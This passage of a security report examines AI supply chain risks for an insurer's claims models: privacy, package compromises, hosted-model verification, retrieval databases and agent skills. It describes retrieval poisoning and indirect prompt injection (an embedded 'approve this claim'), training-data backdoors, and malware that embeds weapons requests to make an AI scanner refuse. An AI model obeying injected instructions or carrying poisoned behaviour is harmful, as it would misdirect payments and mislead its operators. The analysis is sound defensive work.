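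The insurer could instead train on synthetic letters, which another model writes after learning the patterns in the real ones. But that model may also repeat some of the real letters it was trained on.

In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the weight changes to an aggregator, which combines them. This would do little for an insurer with all its letters in one archive, but five insurers could use it to train a joint fraud model without exchanging letters. The weight changes can still reveal something about the letters. The agencies recommend secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs, though they warn that the amount of computation required may limit such techniques. Federated learning also makes it harder to screen for poisoned data, since nobody can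 search all five archives for the same odd phrase.

| Control | If someone copies the stored letters | If a supplier's staff want to read them | If someone questions the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Protects them unless the thief can decrypt | No help if the supplier holds the key | No help |
| Secure enclave | No help once the letters are outside it | Can keep administrators out during training | No help |
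| Masking | Reduces the damage | Reduces the damage | Reduces the damage |
| Federated learning | Avoids a shared archive, but not local theft | Keeps the letters with each participant | No help |
| Differential privacy in training | No help | No help | Limits what the model reveals about any one letter |

The eight agencies group anonymisation, differential privacy and synthetic data together as obfuscation, and write that these methods "do not prevent data extraction attacks" but can limit the damage. This is true of masking, because the attacker can still extract a name, though a false one. But it understates the protection from differential privacy, which limits how much the model can depend on any one letter and so makes that letter harder to extract.

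### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. For the insurer, D might be all 100,000 letters and D′ the same letters without Anna Keller's. M is a procedure with some randomness in it, such as a training program that adds noise. It satisfies the definition if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

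Pr[M(D) in S] is the probability that the procedure, run on D, produces a result in S. The number e is about 2.718. The privacy budget, ε, limits how far the two probabilities can differ, and δ is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. The rule also applies with D and D′ swapped.

S could be the set of all models that reveal Keller's policy number when asked for it. Suppose that training without her letter would produce such a model once in 10,000 runs, and ignore δ for now. With ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so training with her letter could produce one at most 2.7 times in 10,000 runs. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the limit rises to almost 30% of runs.

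The same calculation limits membership inference. Suppose an attacker's test wrongly flags 1% of the letters that were not in the training data. With ε = 1, it can correctly flag at most 2.7% of those that were. With ε = 8, the limit is 99.97%. These are upper limits, and a real attack may correctly flag far fewer. Still, a supplier that used ε = 8 would need test results as well as the definition to show that its model protects individual letters.

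The value of δ should be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. If the insurer set δ to 1 in 100,000, a procedure that published each letter in full with that probability would satisfy the definition, even with ε = 0, yet it would publish one letter on average.

The guarantee also weakens for someone who wrote several letters, unless the insurer treats all of one person's letters as a single record. For ten letters, the factor is e^(10ε), or about 22,000 when ε = 1. For 250 letters, it is e^250, so this guarantee wouldn't usefully limit the fraud ring's influence.

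To train a model with differential privacy, the program usually calculates how each letter would change the weights and scales down any change above a fixed size. It then adds up the changes in a batch, adds random noise, and uses the result to update the weights. More noise gives a smaller ε but makes it harder for the model to learn from rare kinds of claim. The AI data security sheet acknowledges that this protection can reduce accuracy, but it doesn't recommend a value for ε or δ. If the insurer uses this method only for fine-tuning, it protects the letters but not the data the developer used to train the original model.

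### Deleting a letter from a permanent record

Suppose Keller asks the insurer to delete her letter. Data protection law in the EU and the UK gives people a right to erasure in many circumstances, with exceptions such as data that a company needs for a legal claim. But the agencies' AI data security sheet recommends an append-only ledger of changes and, "where feasible", an append-only database for the data itself. The sheet acknowledges that a firm may need to delete old material that is "no longer relevant", but Keller's letter may still be relevant. It also doesn't explain how to delete an entry without breaking the chain.

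Engineers who face this problem in other record systems often keep personal data out of the ledger. The insurer could store the letters separately and record only a random ID, a hash and the history of changes in the ledger. When it deleted Keller's letter, it would add an entry recording the deletion, and the chain would stay intact. The hash should depend on a secret key. Otherwise, anyone with a copy of the letter could hash it and confirm that the insurer once held it.

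Another option is to encrypt each letter with its own key and destroy the key on request, which also makes backup copies unreadable. The agencies recommend this method, called cryptographic erasure, for whole drives, and it can work for single letters too. With either method, the insurer would need legal advice on whether the remaining ledger entry counts as personal data.

The agencies also want every permanent change to a data element stored as a new entry. If the insurer followed this literally when it masked a letter, the unmasked original would stay in the same database, and a thief who copied the database would get both versions. The insurer should keep the original in a more restricted store, or delete it if it is no longer needed.

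Deleting the letter doesn't remove what the model learned from it. The training manifest can show which models used the letter, and the surest remedy is to fine-tune them again without it. For a model the size of the insurer's, this might be possible at the next scheduled retraining. Neither the sheet nor the eight-agency guidance explains when a firm should retrain a model for this reason. ETSI's standard at least includes a principle that old models, like data, need proper disposal.

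One of the fraudsters could also ask the insurer to erase their data, and doing so might destroy evidence of the poisoning. The exception for legal claims may allow the insurer to refuse, but only if it already suspects that something is wrong.

### Masking and fraud investigations

The AI data security sheet recommends both anonymisation and provenance tracking but doesn't discuss how one affects the other. Suppose the fraudsters' 250 letters all gave the same bank account. If the masking program replaces the account number with a different random one each time, an investigator who searches the training data will see 250 apparently unrelated claimants. If it uses the same substitute each time, the investigator can still see that the letters share an account.

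The insurer can also give each masked letter a random ID and keep a separate table that links the IDs to the originals. Few people should have access to the table, and the insurer should log every use. An investigator can then search the masked letters and open the originals only when there is a reason to. However, the letters are not truly anonymous while the table exists, so data protection law will normally still apply to them. Being able to trace a letter is probably worth this drawback for a firm whose customers may be trying to poison its model.

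### Real or synthetic letters

The eight agencies advise firms to prefer real data, or give it more weight, because synthetic data can introduce bias. But when a model needs sensitive material, they suggest generating synthetic data from it. The two recommendations are compatible if synthetic data is the exception. However, nearly every claim letter is sensitive, so the exception could cover the insurer's whole dataset, and the agencies don't explain how to decide when synthetic data should replace real data.

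The choice is hardest for rare claims. Letters about unusual illnesses are among the easiest to trace to their writers, but the program that generates synthetic letters has few of them to learn from and will probably imitate them badly. The insurer could train on masked real letters for common claims, use synthetic letters for the most identifiable cases, and test the model on real letters in a restricted environment. If the model does much worse on real letters about rare illnesses than on synthetic ones, the synthetic letters probably lack something important.

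Synthetic letters can also be poisoned. A program trained on the fraudsters' letters might reproduce their odd phrase, and Clarke and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a habit of answering in German through lists of numbers that contain no German. The insurer should screen the real letters before generating synthetic ones.

### What an inventory gives away

Under the rule from CISA and its partners, a developer can mark its training data and lineage as withheld. This protects the trade secret, but the buyer doesn't get the information.

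Friedman and Leiserson, in the Institute for Security and Technology's memo, suggest that buyers ask for answers to specific questions instead of the full record. A European company under strict privacy laws, for example, may not want a model trained on data from outside any data protection regime. It could ask for an attestation, certificate or third-party assessment that the data meets its requirements. There are precedents for this approach. US government contractors have to certify that they don't use hardware components from three named Chinese companies. The payment card industry's security standard requires an inventory of software components but doesn't prescribe a format or require companies to share it.

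This seems the most workable compromise for the insurer's language model, but an attestation covers only the question the buyer asked. If someone later reports that a particular website was poisoned, the insurer has no records to search, so it has to ask the developer again and rely on the answer. Confirmation from a third-party assessor who has seen the records would be somewhat better evidence than the developer's word.

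Some entries could also help an attacker. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group wants AIBOMs to describe security controls, such as anomaly detection and filters on inputs and outputs. An entry detailed enough to be useful to a buyer would show an attacker which filter to practise against. The G7 document has no rule on what to leave out. The insurer could keep a full list for its own staff and give outsiders a shorter one that marks the withheld entries.

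The G7 examples also include differential privacy techniques, with no mention of ε or δ. A supplier that used ε = 1 and one that used ε = 8 could therefore make the same entry, although the factor e^ε in the guarantee is about 1,100 times larger for the second. Publishing ε, δ and whether the guarantee covers a single letter or everything one person wrote would reveal little about the training data, so a supplier has no good reason to withhold this information.

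## Software libraries, hosted models and agent tools

The insurer stores its letters and weights on machines that run third-party software, so one malicious library can expose both. The documents mostly repeat standard software security advice on libraries and hardware. They are less helpful on hosted models, searchable document collections and add-ons for AI agents, because these can change after the insurer has approved them.

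### What the documents recommend for libraries

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that firms verify downloads with hashes, signatures or provenance records, scan them for malware, and test them by both analysing and running the code. They also advise firms to keep a software bill of materials (SBOM), install security patches, and give each program only the permissions it needs.

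The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that developers pin every dependency to an exact version and check the file against a known hash. It also suggests checking how quickly a library's maintainers respond to reported flaws and whether they still maintain it, since an abandoned library is unlikely to get patches.

Pinning software to a fixed version conflicts with patching it promptly. A firm that always installs the newest version gets both security fixes and malicious releases early.

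### How a lock file would have stopped the LiteLLM attack

The attack on LiteLLM in March 2026 shows how much pinning matters. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours 32 minutes, which is closer to NHS Digital's figure than to LiteLLM's own figure of 40 minutes. The first user report came after 79 minutes. People and programs downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times before the quarantine, but the number of victims is unknown because one build system may download the same package many times a day.

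LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installs a minute, or roughly 258,000 in 152 minutes. The malicious downloads come to about 46% of that, so PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installs took the latest version. This estimate is rough because it uses a weekly average. The attack happened on a Tuesday, and if LiteLLM has more downloads on working days, the true share was lower.

A lock file made before the attack would have protected the insurer. It lists the exact version and hash of every package a program needs, including indirect dependencies, and the installer rejects anything that doesn't match. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` doesn't create a lock file, because it records versions without hashes.

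But a lock file created during those two and a half hours could have recorded the malicious version as the approved one. PyPI therefore also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore recent releases, such as those less than three days old. Two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the cooldown by default for security fixes so that urgent patches aren't delayed.

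If everyone waited three days before installing new releases, there would be fewer early users to report malware. The first person to report the LiteLLM malware noticed it because it disrupted his own machine. However, security companies also scan new releases, and PyPI works with researchers who do this regularly, so cooldowns would probably still work if most firms used them.

The other recommended checks would have helped less. PyPI's hash matched the malicious file, so checking the file against it would not have revealed the attack. Scanning was itself a source of risk, since the attack probably began with the scanner Trivy. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), Trivy's maker had replaced its credentials after an earlier break-in, but not all at once. The attacker may have used a still-valid token to steal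 the new ones. The insurer should pin its security tools as strictly as its other software.

### When the attacker uses the real release process

Provenance records are less reliable against an attacker who gets inside a project's release process. The agencies mention an unnamed AI library that installed cryptocurrency mining software on users' machines in 2024. This is almost certainly Ultralytics, a library for recognising objects in images. Schneier's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* dates the first malicious version to 4 December and puts the library's total downloads at almost 60 million, though this figure does not measure how many users were affected.

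PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) describes two rounds of malicious releases. In the first, the attacker tampered with stored files that the project used during its build, so the project's own process published the malware with a valid provenance record. In the second, the attacker used an old access token that nobody had revoked. Those releases had no provenance record, so a user who required one would have blocked only the second round.

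The same thing happened in May 2026 with stronger provenance records. Attackers ran their own code inside the release process of TanStack, a family of web development libraries, affecting 84 versions of 42 packages. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) reports that the malicious versions carried valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance. That level is meant to prevent forged records, but these records were genuine because the project's own release process had built the packages. The same campaign also hit packages from the AI companies Mistral AI and Guardrails AI.

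In October 2026, attackers published another malicious version of LiteLLM, even though the project had switched to short-lived publishing credentials after the March attack, as PyPI recommends. *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that nobody had revoked. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that two people review code changes, but this doesn't help if an attacker can act as both.

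This time the malicious packages also reached Docker, a service for distributing container images. Users of LiteLLM's official image had been safe in March, but a firm that had moved to the image for that reason would also have needed to pin the image's version.

Since some malicious packages will get through, the insurer also has to limit what they can reach. On 17 November 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework, a toolkit for building AI agents with about 190,000 downloads a month. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the code ran every time Python started, even if no program used the framework. It collected stored passwords and keys and tried to request new ones from cloud services.

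Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security how firms can limit what such code can steal. He recommended installing packages from an internal mirror of approved versions, deleting each build machine after its job, making credentials expire within an hour, and letting machines connect only to approved addresses. This is more useful to the insurer than the agencies' general advice on minimum permissions, but it takes more work.

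The agencies also warn about packages whose names resemble those of well-known ones. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud ‘Hades’ variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* gives examples such as "rsquests", which resembles the library "requests", and "langchain-core-mcp", which looks like part of a toolkit for language model applications. The malware it describes included text asking for help with biological and nuclear weapons, apparently so that an AI scanner would refuse to analyse the file. Conventional scanners still work on it, so the insurer shouldn't rely on a language model alone to check packages.

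### What "trusted sources" can mean

The agencies advise firms to get data and models from trusted and reputable providers, but also to treat everything from the web as untrusted. Firms can do both if they choose suppliers they trust and still check what they receive. The protection they get from using trusted sources also depends on the security of the hub, not just the publisher's reputation. Intruders can break into a hub that a careful developer publishes through, as the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face showed.

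Users create some 700 to 800 new projects on PyPI every day, and PyPI tells users to review a package before they install it. If the insurer keeps its approved models in an internal store, it can put approved libraries there too, so that a later intrusion at the hub cannot alter those copies.

### Hardware and rented machines

For hardware, the agencies recommend existing security practices: signed drivers and firmware, verified boot, logging, and separate networks for administration. Firmware is the built-in software that starts and controls a device. With verified boot, a protected component checks the signature on the first program that runs when the machine starts. That program checks the next one, and so on up to the operating system. If someone has altered a program, the signature check fails and the machine can refuse to run it.

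The agencies consider most of these risks ordinary, except that AI accelerators, the specialized chips that run models, add drivers and firmware that an attacker could target. They give no example of such an attack, so it is hard to judge how much priority the insurer should give to preventing one.

The insurer rents its computers, so it can't do most of this itself. The Coalition for Secure AI divides the work according to who runs the system:

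- On its own premises, a firm has to verify the hardware, firmware and software itself.
- On rented machines, the cloud company looks after the hardware, and the customer secures the operating system, the network settings and access to the model.
- With a managed service, the provider does nearly everything, and the customer controls little beyond logins, network connections and what data it sends.

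For its two in-house models, the insurer is therefore most likely to make mistakes in its own settings, such as leaving a storage folder that anyone can read. The coalition also warns about such misconfiguration.

### How far firms follow this advice

For *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption*, Williams and Migues (2025) interviewed 61 people at nine software companies about 73 security tasks. They scored each company on each task from 0 (not started) to 1 (fully adopted).

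| Task | Average score |
|---|---|
| Automated security scanning | 0.97 |
| Updating dependencies | 0.44 |
| Using trusted repositories | 0.25 |
| Short-lived credentials | 0.22 |
| Delivering an SBOM with the product | 0.19 |
| Using SBOMs from suppliers | 0.03 |
| Reproducible builds | 0.03 |

These figures are average levels of progress across nine companies, not shares of companies. Scores were in steps of 0.25, so an average of 0.03 means that one company had begun to look at the task and eight had not. Eight companies had fully adopted scanning, and the ninth nearly had.

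Williams and Migues found that the most widely adopted tasks were mostly ones companies had started before supply chain attacks drew much attention. Measures against malicious components scored much lower, and developers could often add any package they liked. The closest adoption score for pinned dependencies is 0.58, but it covers a broader task on security features, so it is weak evidence about the use of lock files.

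Williams and Migues chose firms with mature security teams that were already working on supply chain risk, so an average software firm probably does less. But the interviews took place in 2022 and 2023, and adoption may have risen since. The study also wasn't about AI. Still, the insurer shouldn't assume that a supplier uses SBOMs or restricts its developers' downloads just because it scans its software.

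### Checking which model answered

A lock file works because a package file stays the same once the insurer has approved it. This is not true of several other components:

| Component | What the insurer can hash | What may change later |
|---|---|---|
| Library | The package file | Nothing, if pinned |
| Hosted model | Nothing | The weights, their precision or the settings |
| Retrieval database, a searchable store of documents for the model | Each document | The contents, every day |
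| Downloaded skill, an add-on for an agent | Its code and instructions | Anything it fetches when it runs |
| Remote tool server | Its description of what it offers | The program behind it |

Hosted models are the hardest of these to check. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that a provider may change how it runs a model without notice, and that customers can't detect some of the resulting changes in behaviour. A provider, or a reseller that passes requests on to another company, could also save money by using a smaller model or less precise weights.

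Zhou and colleagues define what an honest service would have to satisfy. For every request *x*:

D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε, and the bill equals the published price for the tokens actually used

M\*(x) is the probability distribution over answers that the model in the contract would give, and S(x) is the distribution for the service the customer actually gets. D measures the distance between the two, and ε allows for small, harmless differences between machines. A customer who sees only individual answers can't check either condition. The bill is especially hard to check for reasoning models, because providers charge for hidden tokens that often outnumber the visible ones by more than ten to one.

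Zhou and colleagues found that none of the seven groups of frameworks and laws they examined requires that customers can verify which model processed a request or how many tokens the provider billed. The eight-agency guidance doesn't fill this gap, because it relies on vendor assessments and contracts. The coalition comes closer by advising customers to ask for cryptographic proof that the provider's system matches its declared configuration, but this advice places no duty on providers.

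Zhou and colleagues cite an audit from mid-2024 by Gao and colleagues, who tested 31 endpoints, the addresses at which nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models. At 11 of the 31, the answers differed measurably from those of the weights that Meta had released. Customers therefore can't rely on an endpoint's name to know what runs behind it. The differences don't prove that anyone deceived customers, since a provider may reduce the precision of weights openly or make a mistake in its software. The audit is more than two years old and covers only open-weight models.

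The insurer can run the same kind of test if its hosted model is open-weight. It would send a set of prompts to both the service and a copy of the released weights on a machine it trusts, collecting about ten answers per prompt from each. A program then measures how much the two sets of answers differ and estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. The method detected a range of changes with a median success rate of 77.4%, so passing the test once doesn't guarantee that the hosted model is unchanged.

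For a closed model, the insurer has no original to compare with. It can save the service's answers to a fixed set of invented letters and repeat the test every week, which may show that something has changed but not what. If it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it should expect two or three a year even if nothing changes, so it would be sensible to repeat a failed test before complaining to the provider.

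Stronger proof requires the provider's cooperation. The coalition suggests signed responses or zero-knowledge proofs for high-security uses. Signing protects the answer on its way to the customer, but a provider can still sign the output of the wrong model. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced the answer without revealing the model's weights. Zhou and colleagues describe one system that can do this for models with up to 13 billion parameters, but each proof takes up to 15 minutes.

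Secure hardware looks more practical. A chip can prove what software it is running, and on one recent type of accelerator this protection slows most queries by less than 7%. The insurer can't turn on the protection itself, but it can prefer providers that offer it.

Hosted models can also leak the insurer's requests to other customers who share the same machines, a risk the agencies mention only in general terms. Many services store the processed beginning of a prompt so that later requests with the same beginning run faster. Another customer can therefore test a guess at a prompt's text by measuring whether the answer comes back unusually quickly. Zhou and colleagues cite a late 2024 audit of 17 providers that found such storage at eight, seven of which shared it between users. The insurer should ask whether its provider keeps each customer's stored prompts separate.

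### Retrieval databases

Suppose the insurer also wants its model to use current policy terms, repair prices and past decisions. It could put these in a retrieval database instead of retraining the model. A program splits each document into passages, and a second model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a letter arrives, the system finds the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the letter's and adds them to the prompt.

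An attacker who can add documents to the database a model searches doesn't need to poison its training data. In one attack that Zhou and colleagues describe, adding five malicious texts for each targeted question to a database of millions of documents produced the attacker's answer about 90% of the time. The attacker writes the five texts to match the question closely, so the search retrieves them. An attacker can also use indirect prompt injection, in which a passage contains instructions, such as "approve this claim", that the model mistakes for the insurer's.

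The eight agencies' advice to quarantine and test outside data before use suits a dataset that arrives once, but it is harder to follow when clerks add hundreds of documents a day. The agencies mention knowledge bases and indirect prompt injection but give no separate advice on retrieval. For retrieval systems, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking documents as they come in, restricting who can change the database, keeping different customers' collections apart, and recording where each entry came from.

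The insurer could first separate documents its staff approved from anything a claimant sent. The model could then look up policy terms only in the approved collection, so a fraudster's letter would not be retrieved as one. The insurer should also keep dated copies of the database so it can check what the model read before a disputed decision.

Poisoning is easier to undo in a retrieval system than in a trained model. Once the insurer finds the malicious documents, it can delete them and their embeddings, and the next answer won't use them. Researchers have reconstructed text close to the original from embeddings, so the embeddings need the same protection as the documents.

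### Agent skills and tool servers

If the insurer lets its model act as an agent, it may want add-ons made by other people. A skill is usually a folder of written instructions for the agent, often with code. A plugin serves a similar purpose inside a particular product. A tool server is a separate program that provides the agent with functions, such as searching files, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol.

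The code in each can contain ordinary malware, and the instructions can lead a well-behaved agent to do harm with tools it already has. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss an instruction to send every claim file to an outside address.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, collects several counts from early 2026:

| What researchers examined | Number of skills | Result |
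|---|---|---|
| The marketplace of OpenClaw, an open-source agent | 2,857 | 341 malicious (11.9%) |
| The same marketplace by mid-February | More than 10,700 | 824 malicious (under 8%) |
| Several skill registries | 42,447 | 26.1% with at least one vulnerability |
| Several agent platforms | 98,380 | 157 confirmed malicious (0.16%) |

The rates of malicious skills differ by a factor of about 75. One likely reason is that 335 of the first 341 came from a single campaign, which was flooding one marketplace at the time of the count. The lowest rate includes only confirmed cases across many platforms. Bhardwaj writes that this count corroborates the 26.1% figure, but it doesn't, because a vulnerable skill may be badly written rather than malicious. The scanner that produced the 26.1% figure was also wrong in about 13% of the cases it flagged.

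All of these figures are second-hand, and Bhardwaj uses them to introduce his own scanner. In his test on 540 skills, 270 of them malicious, the scanner raised no false alarms, but the published scores imply that it missed 20 malicious skills. Scanning is worthwhile, but a clean result is not enough reason to give a skill access to payments.

The main supply chain documents contain little specific advice on skills. The agencies note that agents may raise their own security concerns and refer readers to OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications. That list includes "excessive agency", which means giving a model more functions, permissions or freedom than its task needs. In December 2025, OWASP published a separate Top 10 for agentic applications, which includes supply chain flaws.

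The Coalition for Secure AI's advice is more concrete, though it predates the skill marketplaces. The coalition recommends that firms list every tool and plugin a model can use, limit the model to read-only functions where possible, and grant other permissions one at a time. It also recommends filters that check for injected instructions.

The permissions deserve more trust than the filters. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which attacks got past all twelve of the tested defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, mostly with success rates above 90%. The original tests of most of those defences had reported almost no successful attacks. Permissions enforced by the surrounding software don't depend on whether the model recognises a trick. They do make the agent less flexible, because it can't do anything the insurer didn't foresee.

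Tool servers make such limits harder to set. According to Bhardwaj, a server that uses the Model Context Protocol declares what inputs it accepts and what outputs it returns, but not what it needs access to. A server that offers file search could also run commands on the machine, and the protocol cannot detect or prevent this. The insurer therefore has to impose the limits from outside, for example by running the server in an isolated environment that contains only the files it should search.

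A downloaded skill needs the same care as custom code in a model repository, and someone also has to read its instructions. If a server runs on someone else's machine, the insurer can check only whether its description has changed. If the agent has to use such a server, the insurer could let it look up repair prices there but still have a clerk approve every payment.

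## What suppliers must provide and what buyers must ask for

The insurer can hash files and restrict an agent's permissions without help, but only its suppliers know how they filtered their training data or when they plan to replace a hosted model. The documents therefore also set out what suppliers should provide and what buyers should ask for. Suppliers are obliged to follow most of this advice only if a contract or a law requires it.

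### Who has to do what

The AI data security sheet from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and other agencies divides most of the work between data curators and data consumers. Curators publish hashes, periodically download the data again to check for changes, and vouch for the dataset. Consumers check the hashes, sign the dataset on receipt, and protect it afterwards. The insurer consumes the public image list but curates its own claim letters, so it has to do both jobs for the letters.

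The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) defines three main roles. Developers create or adapt a model or AI system, system operators deploy one, and data custodians control data permissions and integrity. One organisation can have several roles. The insurer has all three, because it fine-tunes a model, runs it and controls the letters. For the hosted model, the vendor is the developer and the insurer is the operator.

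The code assigns most documentation duties to developers, so when the insurer fine-tunes the language model, it takes on duties it would otherwise expect of a supplier, such as recording where the training data came from. A firm that thinks of itself only as a customer could easily miss this.

The UK government says its AI security code probably doesn't cover firms that offer or sell models without developing or deploying them, and refers those firms to its codes on software and governance. This exclusion seems to apply to model hubs that only distribute other people's models, even though impostors use hubs to spread lookalike models. ETSI's standard EN 304 223 otherwise follows the code closely but omits the exclusion. However, none of the roles it defines clearly covers a hub either.

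The other group is the claimants. Both documents define "affected entities" as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on them. A claimant whose claim the model rejects is directly affected, so the definition leaves out the person with the most at stake. This is probably a drafting error that ETSI copied. It has little practical effect because the "affected entities" role matters mainly for a recommendation to support people after a security incident.

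NIST's SP 800-218A distinguishes producers of models, producers of AI systems and acquirers. Its tasks are written for producers, but acquirers can base their own requirements on them. Two are especially useful to a buyer. One is to give suppliers of third-party components the organisation's security requirements, including those for model development. The other is to verify the integrity, provenance and security of acquired models and datasets, and to scan and test them before use. The insurer is also a producer of its claims system, so both tasks apply to it directly.

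### What to put in a contract

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest five terms for contracts with AI vendors:

- limits on the vendor's use of the customer's data for training
- separate cloud residencies
- audit rights
- continuity requirements
- a shared responsibility model, which sets out who does which security task

The eight-agency guidance introduces this list with "could include", so the items are suggestions. Elsewhere it says more firmly that organisations "should" put security requirements in contracts. The first edition, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) issued alone, already gave that advice. The March 2026 revision added that organisations should investigate vendors' security, verify their software, and make sure that suppliers report vulnerabilities and incidents as soon as they discover them. It also tells organisations to require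 an AIBOM and an SBOM.

The insurer can try to negotiate all five terms with its hosted-model vendor. A clause that only forbids training on the letters would still let the vendor store them for years, show them to reviewers or pass them to a subcontractor. The clause should also cover these uses and the model's answers, which may repeat parts of a letter. The insurer would still find it hard to detect a breach of the clause, and might learn of one only through a leak or an audit.

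The agencies don't define "separate cloud residencies". The phrase could refer to the country where the vendor stores the data, or to keeping one customer's data apart from another's, so the insurer should ask for both. Separation matters because some hosted services have shared stored prompts between customers.

*AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), from the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, recommends that customers require vendors to provide an "Application Assurance Report" before signing and periodically afterwards, for example every year. The contract should give the customer the right to audit the report and the evidence behind it. This is more realistic than asking to inspect the vendor's systems, because a vendor with thousands of customers is unlikely to let each of them do that.

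The alliance advises customers to review the vendor's own credentials, such as a SOC 2 report (an independent auditor's report on a service company's controls), and how it vets its model suppliers, then check a sample of the evidence for the most important models. It advises against assessing every company in the vendor's supply chain. An insurer with a small security team could manage these checks. A SOC 2 report may show that the vendor controls access to customers' data, but it is not a test of the model for backdoors.

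Continuity terms usually cover a service that stops working, but a vendor can also replace the model behind a service that stays online. The UK government says that developers should help operators prepare for model changes, for example with preview access and versioned APIs, which let a customer keep using a particular version. The insurer should ask for enough notice to repeat its tests, and for the old version to stay available in the meantime. Advance notice would also help it meet a stricter provision of the code, under which operators "shall" tell their users, in this case the claims handlers, before they update a model.

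The Cloud Security Alliance has a longer list of terms that service agreements "must" include, though its framework is voluntary too:

| Subject | Eight-agency guidance | UK code and EN 304 223 | Cloud Security Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on customer data | Suggested limit | Vendor shall explain how it uses the data | Data ownership and control |
| Audit | Suggested right | Buyer shall carry out due diligence | Right to audit and third-party assessment |
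| Incidents | Suppliers should report on discovery | Suppliers should help contain the effects | Incident management and communication |
| Changes to the service | No specific term | Developers should support testing of changes | Change management process |
| End of the contract | Continuity requirements | Secure disposal of data and models | Termination, portability and resilience |
| Compensation | No advice | No advice | Liability and financial remedies |

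The alliance's text needs editing before anyone puts it in a contract. It expands SSRM as both "shared security responsibility model" and "supply chain security risk management". Its advice to customers on assessing the security of their supply chain is mostly about staff training.

A large vendor may refuse to change its standard terms for one insurer. The insurer's bargaining power then lies mainly in its choice of vendor or service plan, and it should decide beforehand which terms it can't do without. Limits on storage and training matter most, because the insurer can't take back leaked letters. Prompt incident reports and notice of model changes come next, because the insurer can't act on events it doesn't know about.

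### When the publisher owes the buyer nothing

The publisher of the open-weight language model hasn't agreed to do anything for the insurer. The licence lets the insurer use the model, and licences of this kind usually disclaim any warranty. The insurer can ask the publisher for an AIBOM, but it has no payment to withhold if the publisher ignores the request.

The UK's voluntary code also covers developers of open-source models, although the government calls some provisions "less applicable" to them. The code uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Developers shall release hashes for the model components they share, and shall document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how they used it. But the code only recommends that they give operators documentation that includes the sources of the training data. A developer could therefore meet every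 documentation requirement without telling operators where its training data came from.

The government recommends that developers record at least the source of each item, such as the web address, and the date and time they obtained it. The stated purpose is to let developers find out whether a reported attack affected their data. In a split-view attack, for example, the developer can compare the recorded date with the day the domain changed hands. The insurer would depend on the developer to check the record and report the result.

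Other provisions put the burden on the insurer, which makes them more useful when there is no contract. An operator that chooses a poorly documented or poorly secured model shall:

1. justify the choice in writing
2. assess the risks and put controls in place to reduce them
3. share the documentation with its users, who in this case are the claims handlers

Developers and operators shall also repeat the evaluations of any released model they plan to use. The insurer might justify its choice on the grounds that the model made fewer errors on its test letters than two better-documented alternatives. Its controls might include safe file formats and a clerk's approval for each payment. The code gives the lack of another supplier as an example of a justification but sets no minimum standard, so a careless firm could give almost any reason.

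The insurer could also pay another company to host or support the same open-weight model. That company could promise that its files match the publisher's and that it will report incidents. It probably knows no more than the insurer about the original training data, so it may refuse to warrant that data. A warranty might get the insurer compensation after an attack, but it wouldn't help the insurer detect the poisoning.

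### Whether anyone can certify clean data

The AI data security sheet from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and other agencies calls for certification in three places, with different wording. Data consumers should "strongly consider" requiring dataset and model providers to formally certify that their systems are free from known compromised data. Developers of foundation models need to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data. Curators should be able to certify, as far as they can, that a dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when they published it.

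The agencies don't name a scheme that issues such a certificate, or a standard for an auditor to apply. The nearest certificates in the other documents cover different things. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests that customers require SOC 2 reports or certification to ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, but both deal with an organisation's controls. An assessor could use ETSI's TS 104 216, the companion specification for assessing AI systems against EN 304 223, to check whether a developer had documented its public training data, but good documentation doesn't show that the data is clean. In practice, the insurer should expect a statement signed by the supplier itself.

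The value of such a statement depends mostly on what "known" means, because a supplier that never looked for poisoned data could honestly sign it. The agencies don't refer to any shared list of compromised datasets, so two suppliers could check against different reports and both claim their data is free of known problems.

The wording of the curators' certificate, by contrast, is too broad. COYO-700M, one of the datasets the agencies mention, has about 700 million images. If one caption in a million were wrong, the dataset would contain about 700 inaccurate items. No curator could rule out errors at that rate, which is presumably why the agencies added "to the best of their ability".

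This certificate also adds little to the hashes as a defence against split-view poisoning, although the agencies recommend it for that purpose. In this attack, someone changes the pictures after the dataset comes out, for example by buying an expired domain and replacing every picture on it. The hashes protect against this, but the certificate covers only the day of publication and would remain true after the change.

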